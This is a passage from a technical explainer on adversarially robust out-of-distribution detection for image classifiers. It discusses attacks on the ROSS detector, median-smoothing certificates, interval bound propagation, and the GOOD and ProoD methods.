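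That may explain the weak result, but it doesn't make the test strong. An attacker who knows about ROSS can always use the attack on the base score, so the best adaptive attack must be at least as strong as that one. The test shows that this version of EOT was not the best attack. Obvious improvements would be to use more noise draws and to start from the image that the base attack produced, then reduce D.

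They also found that attacks without gradients couldn't reliably degrade ROSS within 8/255, which is some evidence that its gradients aren't misleading. But these attacks search slowly when scores are noisy, and Popovic and colleagues warned about exactly this kind of defence. Since ROSS is already near 50% at 8/255, even a modest improvement in the attack would again make the ranking worse than guessing.

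### What the noise can guarantee

Median smoothing can come with a proof that no attack will move the median beyond certain limits. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) established this in *Detection as Regression*, a paper on locating objects in images. Let q(p) be the value below which a fraction p of the noisy scores of the original image fall, so that q(0.5) is the median. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most R, the new median lies between

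q(Φ(−R/σ)) and q(Φ(R/σ))

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is less than t. If R equals σ, these are about the 16th and 84th percentiles. Suppose 16% of an image's noisy energy scores lie below 6 and 16% lie above 8. No perturbation of that length can then move the median outside the range from 6 to 8.

The ratio R/σ comes from comparing the attack with the noise along the attack's direction. The noise has a standard deviation of σ in every direction, and the attack shifts the image by R in one of them. If R is much smaller than σ, the noisy copies of the original and attacked images overlap heavily, so most of their scores must agree. If R is much larger, the two sets of copies barely overlap, and we can infer almost nothing about one set's scores from the other's.

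A change of 8/255 in each of 3,072 values has a length of

(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74

With noise of 0.1, R/σ is about 17.4, and Φ(−17.4) is about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁸. The certificate then only bounds the new median between the lowest and highest scores one could ever expect to see, so it gives no protection.

This calculation assumes that the noise is added to pixel values between 0 and 1. Stoica and colleagues don't specify the scale, and detectors built on OpenOOD often work with normalised images, as PRO does. If the noise is added to normalised images, 0.1 corresponds to only about 0.025 on the original scale and R/σ is about 70, so the certificate still gives no useful guarantee.

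Noise of 0.1 on the original scale does provide a certificate at smaller budgets. R equals σ when each pixel value changes by about 0.46/255, less than half of one step in an ordinary image file. Using 25 noisy copies imposes a similar limit of about 0.56/255, because even the highest of 25 scores is a 95% reliable upper bound only for percentiles up to about the 89th.

To reach R = σ at 8/255, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.74, nearly twice the range of a pixel. ROSS already performs close to chance on clean CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.25. Retraining the classifier on noisy images would let it tolerate more noise, but the classifier would no longer be unchanged, and noise of 1.74 would still leave very little of the picture to recognise.

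Failing to certify a score doesn't prove that an attack exists. The guarantee covers every perturbation up to a given length, including ones that change a few pixels a lot, so it is stricter than needed for a limit of 8/255 per pixel. It also bounds the median but not the bonus. ROSS might be more robust than one can prove, but the evidence for that comes from the attacks that Stoica and colleagues tried.

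### Training for a guarantee

A classifier can provide a usable guarantee against attack if it is trained to do so. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced GOOD, which trains the network to keep its confidence low on every image within a small distance of an unfamiliar one.

To bound the confidence, GOOD uses interval bound propagation. Each pixel value starts as an interval from x − ε to x + ε, and the method computes an interval for every unit in the network, layer by layer. A weighted sum of values with half-widths rᵢ gets a half-width of

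Σᵢ |wᵢ| rᵢ

In the first layer this is ε Σ|wᵢ|, exactly the shift that an attacker can cause in a linear logit. ReLU simply acts on both ends of the interval. At the output, the intervals limit how far any logit can exceed the others. If no logit can exceed another by more than 0.5 and there are ten classes, the MSP can't be higher than

1 / (1 + 9 exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.155

This limit holds for every attack within the budget, whether or not anyone has thought of it yet.

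The intervals always contain the true values but can be much too wide. Suppose two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but the method treats them separately and gives an interval from −1 to 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so the bounds for an ordinary deep network are useless. GOOD therefore trains the network to minimise the upper bound on its confidence on a collection of unrelated images, which forces the intervals to stay narrow.

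This restricts the whole classifier. In a later paper, *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2022), the same three researchers describe the earlier method as hard to train and say that it significantly limits accuracy. Their replacement, ProoD, puts the guarantee in a separate network. This discriminator outputs d(x), the probability that an image is familiar. If cₖ(x) is an ordinary classifier's probability for class k, the combined probability is

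pₖ(x) = d(x) cₖ(x) + (1 − d(x)) / K

where K is the number of classes. When d(x) is near 1, the classifier's probabilities pass through almost unchanged, and when it is near 0, every class gets about 1/K. The predicted label stays the same as long as d(x) is positive, because the formula multiplies all the cₖ by the same number and adds the same amount to each.

Only the discriminator needs interval bounds. If they show that d can't exceed D anywhere within the budget, then

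MSP ≤ D + (1 − D) / K

With ten classes and D = 0.2, the combined MSP can't exceed 0.28, even if the attacker raises the ordinary classifier's top class probability to 1. A familiar image with d = 0.9 and a top class probability of 0.98 has a combined MSP of about 0.89, well above that limit.

Such bounds also give a guaranteed AUROC, calculated by comparing the scores of clean familiar images with the highest score that each OOD image's bound allows. This is a lower limit on the detector's AUROC under any attack on OOD images within the budget, whereas an AUROC measured with PGD is only an upper limit on its AUROC in the worst case. A guaranteed 55% would therefore be stronger evidence than ROSS's 59% at the same budget.

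However, both methods certify CIFAR-10 images at a smaller perturbation budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255, which is less than a third of 8/255. The discriminator also has to be simple enough to keep its intervals narrow, which makes it worse at recognising unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. If D is 0.9 for such an image, its MSP can still reach 0.91, so the guarantee is of no use.

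The guarantee also covers only OOD images that an attacker tries to pass off as familiar. An attacker can still lower the score of a familiar image by making the ordinary classifier unsure. In the example with d = 0.9, reducing the top class probability from 0.98 to 0.3 lowers the combined MSP to 0.28, the same as the limit for the unfamiliar image. The formula doesn't protect the label or the ordinary classifier's energy score from attack.

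The result also depends on which out-of-distribution (OOD) images were used as examples in training. Mirzaei Sadeghlou and Mathis (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, argue that adversarial training with outliers often falls short partly because OOD images can arise in many ways. A bound from ProoD is valid for any image, but it may be too high to be useful for a new kind of image.

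Training a detector on attacked images doesn't by itself produce a bound, or even a good OOD detector. *Energy-Shaped Manifold Projections Enable Adversarial Detection* adds a small trained network that gives attacked images high energy. The resulting score detects label attacks made with PGD and the fast gradient sign method on a classifier that isn't robust, but it rejects few unrelated images.

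GOOD and ProoD therefore differ from post-hoc scores, which reuse an existing classifier's features. GOOD changes the features by training the classifier differently. ProoD can leave an existing classifier's labels unchanged, but its discriminator computes its own features from the pixels. Two images that collide in the classifier's features can still have different discriminator features, so the collision argument doesn't apply to the discriminator. But ProoD requires the engineer to train and run a second network and find suitable outliers for it, which post-hoc scores were meant to avoid.
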